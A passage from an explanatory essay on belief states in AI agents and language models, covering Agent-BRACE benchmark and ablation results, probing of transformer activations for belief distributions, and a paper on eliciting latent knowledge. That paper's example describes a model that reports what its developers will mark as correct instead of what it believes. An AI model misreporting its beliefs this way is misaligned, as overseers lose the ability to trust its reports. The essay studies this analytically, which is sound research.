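| ReAct (reasons in writing before acting), no training | 29.2 | 47.8 | 13.5 |
| ReAct, trained | 45.3 | 54.2 | 13.0 |
| Direct-Action (acts on the full history), trained | 58.3 | 74.0 | 75.5 |
| MEM1 (keeps a compact running memory) | 37.3 | 45.0 | 10.0 |
| PABU (keeps an account of progress and selected observations) | 59.5 | 62.7 | 32.5 |
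| Agent-BRACE | 72.8 | 79.3 | 69.0 |

The figures are percentages of games won. Agent-BRACE has the highest average with both models, 13.3 points above PABU with the smaller model and 5.3 points above Direct-Action with the larger. But on Cooking with the larger model, it does worse than Direct-Action and slightly worse than the untrained base model. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks, Agent-BRACE succeeds 30.7 percent of the time, compared with 27.9 percent for Direct-Action.

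The comparison with Direct-Action is the most interesting because Direct-Action sees the full history, which contains everything needed to compute a belief state. Agent-BRACE therefore can't do better by having more information when it acts. Singh and colleagues suggest that long histories make the relevant facts hard to find, whereas Agent-BRACE's context stays nearly constant in length. But its advantage could also come from its second model or from its training rewards, which, unlike Direct-Action's, use the true state of the game. Without the tracking and correctness scores, its average with the larger model falls to 75.3, only 1.3 points above Direct-Action. Oddly, its Cooking score rises from 69 to 82.

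### What the labels contribute

Singh and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time:

| Version | 3B model, average | 4B model, average |
|---|---|---|
| Full Agent-BRACE | 72.8 | 79.3 |
| Only two labels, "confirmed" and "unknown" | 68.3 | 65.3 |
| Belief model rewarded only for task success | 71.3 | 60.8 |
| Belief model frozen, only the policy model trained | 51.3 | 56.7 |
| Frozen belief model that writes a summary | 39.4 | 45.3 |

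The agent scores more than 33 points lower with a summary than with the full system, but this overstates the value of the labels because the summary version also lacks a trained belief model. A fairer comparison uses a frozen belief model that still writes labeled claims, which scores about 12 points higher than the summary version. The two-label version is an even better test because it has a trained belief model and differs from the full system only in its labels, which record much the same information as a planner's list of known facts. Removing the degrees of belief in between lowers the score by 4.5 points with the smaller model and 14 with the larger.

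The labels help even though they are poor probabilities. To measure their accuracy, Singh and colleagues assigned each label a number, from 1 for "confirmed" through 0.5 for "possible" to 0 for "unknown", and computed the Brier score, the average squared difference between this number and the truth (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one). The score fell from 0.40 to 0.28 over the first 14 steps of a game, where lower is better. A forecaster who always answered 50 percent would score 0.25, although Singh and colleagues describe their result as better than chance.

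Much of the error may come from the scale, which puts "unknown" at the bottom, below "doubtful", and so treats having no evidence for a claim as being sure that it is false. Claims labeled "unknown" were true 68 percent of the time at early steps and 54 percent at late ones. The labels at the top of the scale were accurate, with at least 95 percent of "confirmed" claims and 91 percent of "almost certain" ones true. The diversity score may also make the model more cautious, since a model that marked everything it had seen as "confirmed" would lose reward.

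Labeling each claim still doesn't record how the claims are connected. If the agent marks both "the key is in the chest" and "the key is in the drawer" as possible, the labels don't show that finding the chest empty makes the drawer more likely. The format doesn't preserve this connection, though the belief model can write it down as a further claim or work it out again when needed.

### Probability distributions inside a transformer

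Agent-BRACE makes a model write down its uncertainty, but a model might also encode uncertainty internally without being prompted to. Most language models are transformers, networks that process text through a series of layers and pass numbers called activations between them. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for probability distributions in the activations of small transformers.

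They trained these models on strings from hidden Markov models, simple random processes that move between hidden states and emit a token at each move. One of the paper's examples emits 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats. An observer who knows the rule but joins partway through has to infer the position in the cycle from the digits. By Bayes' theorem, its probabilities after three different starts are:

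| Digits seen so far | Next is the fixed 0 | Next is the fixed 1 | Next is the random digit | Chance that the next digit is 0 | If it is 0, chance that the one after is also 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

All three observers make the same prediction about the next digit, but after they all see a 0, they make different predictions about the following digit. Similarly, the robots with orders A and B held the same beliefs until they received a particular report.

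Shai and colleagues tested whether a transformer trained only to predict the next token still keeps differences that don't affect that prediction. They fed it every possible input and, for each one, computed the correct distribution over the hidden states of the process that generated the data. They then used linear regression to look for a single linear map from the activations to those distributions. For a process with three hidden states, the correct distributions form a fractal in a triangle, and the map recovered a close copy of it from the 64 activations in the final layer. The fractal emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when they fitted the map to 20 percent of the inputs and tested it on the rest, but it vanished when they shuffled which distribution went with which input.

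The harder test used a process that emits two random digits and then a third that depends on both. An ideal observer of this process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next token. Distances between the transformer's encodings of these states closely matched distances between the true belief distributions (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The model had therefore encoded differences between states that matter only for predicting later tokens. Shai and colleagues found these differences by combining the activations of all the layers. The final layer alone did not contain them, as expected, since it only has to produce the next token.

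### From toy processes to ordinary text

Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, tried a more realistic setup. No one can write down the hidden states behind English, so Jerpelea added a known hidden variable. A language model with 2 billion parameters generated ordinary-looking text while a program nudged its activations in one of eight directions, arranged in a ring. At each token, the program kept the current direction with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbors. A student model with 110 million parameters then trained on about 100 million tokens of this text, without any information about the directions.

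Jerpelea could calculate the correct probability of each direction at every token, and looked for these probabilities in the student's activations. The best layer gave R² = 0.49. The activations favored the true direction 58 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for an exact calculation and 12.5 percent for guessing.

Most of this result doesn't depend on the student having learned how the directions change. A second student was trained on text in which the direction could change to any of the other seven, not just to a neighbor. It still reached R² = 0.41 on the original text, probably because twenty or so tokens written under one direction are enough to recognize it. The first student scored 0.08 higher, which is evidence that it also used the ring. The two students did equally well before the first change of direction in each document, where knowing the neighbors doesn't help.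 Jerpelea also averaged the first student's activations for each direction and tested all 2,520 ways of arranging the eight averages on a circle. The true arrangement fitted best for the first student but didn't stand out for the second.

There is little evidence on larger models. According to Jerpelea, Sarfati and colleagues gave a pretrained language model numbers drawn from a bell curve in 2026 and found that it tracked their mean and variance, adjusting when these changed. Jerpelea regards this as a single case study. A 2026 follow-up by Shai's group, again with artificial processes, found that a transformer facing several hidden processes at once keeps a separate distribution for each. This would save a lot of space, since three independent processes with three states each need 9 probabilities when stored separately and 27 when stored together. If the processes influence one another,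 though, separate distributions lose the connection between them, as separate groups do in CAN+.

### What a model says and what fixes its next answer

A language model's parameters and the text it has been given determine its next answer, apart from any random choice among likely tokens. In that sense, they fix how the model will respond to any further news. A belief state also needs a map like Bel, which extracts what the agent believes now. A CAN+ agent's program includes this map, but it is unclear what the map should be for a language model.

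A model may not answer honestly when asked what it believes. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that no training based only on feedback about a model's behavior can guarantee that it reports its beliefs honestly, even if all the feedback is correct. In their example, a program answers questions about the weather from instrument readings. Its developers can check its answers about temperature, rain and wind, but not about sunshine, which no instrument measures.

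Two programs would earn full marks in training. One gives its own best estimate of the answer, and the other predicts which answer the developers will mark as correct. As long as the developers mark correctly, the two give the same answers, so feedback can't favor one over the other. Their answers may differ when the developers can be wrong. Suppose the wind gauge jams at zero and the developers still trust it, but the program can tell from other readings that it is windy. The first program reports wind and the second reports none. Both may have the same information about the weather, so the second program's answer shows what it expects the developers to accept rather than what it would rely on if it had to act.

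A model's answers over a series of reports reveal more than a single answer does. One could tell a model p and q, in either order, then tell it that they are not both true, and compare the results. A difference wouldn't in itself be a fault, since order matters in lexicographic revision, though not when weights are added. Reaching different conclusions from "p" and "not not p" would be harder to justify. Stated confidence needs a similar test. Agent-BRACE's figures show how often claims with each confidence label are true, but not whether the agent gives up a "probable" claim more readily than an "almost certain" one. Claims with the same probability can differ in how easily new evidence changes them, as with the fair coin and the coin of unknown bias discussed earlier.

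Friedl and colleagues note that AI systems may not have interpretable beliefs, and there are serious arguments for this view. In the experiments on activations, the researchers chose the hidden states and already knew the correct probabilities. With ordinary text they would have neither the states nor the probabilities, and a regression that searches for an arbitrary quantity may find something that merely correlates with it. A successful regression also shows only that the activations contain the information, not that the model uses it. Finally, the hidden states in these experiments belong to the process that produces the text. A model that predicts a conspiracy theorist's blog well has to track what the author thinks, which is different from believing it.

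The case for attributing belief states to language models is strongest when later behavior depends on distinctions that the current answer doesn't show, as in the processes with 36 belief states. A model can't predict later tokens in those processes well without telling such cases apart, and its activations contain the differences it needs. Friedl and colleagues similarly define an agent's beliefs as a causal model of its world, and call an agent robustly capable if it would act in the best way after any change in that world. This makes belief a matter of what the agent would do in many circumstances. The approach is close to Rott's definition of a belief state as a function from sequences of new information to belief sets, but it leaves open how an observer who can ask only a limited number of questions could find out which function a given model has.
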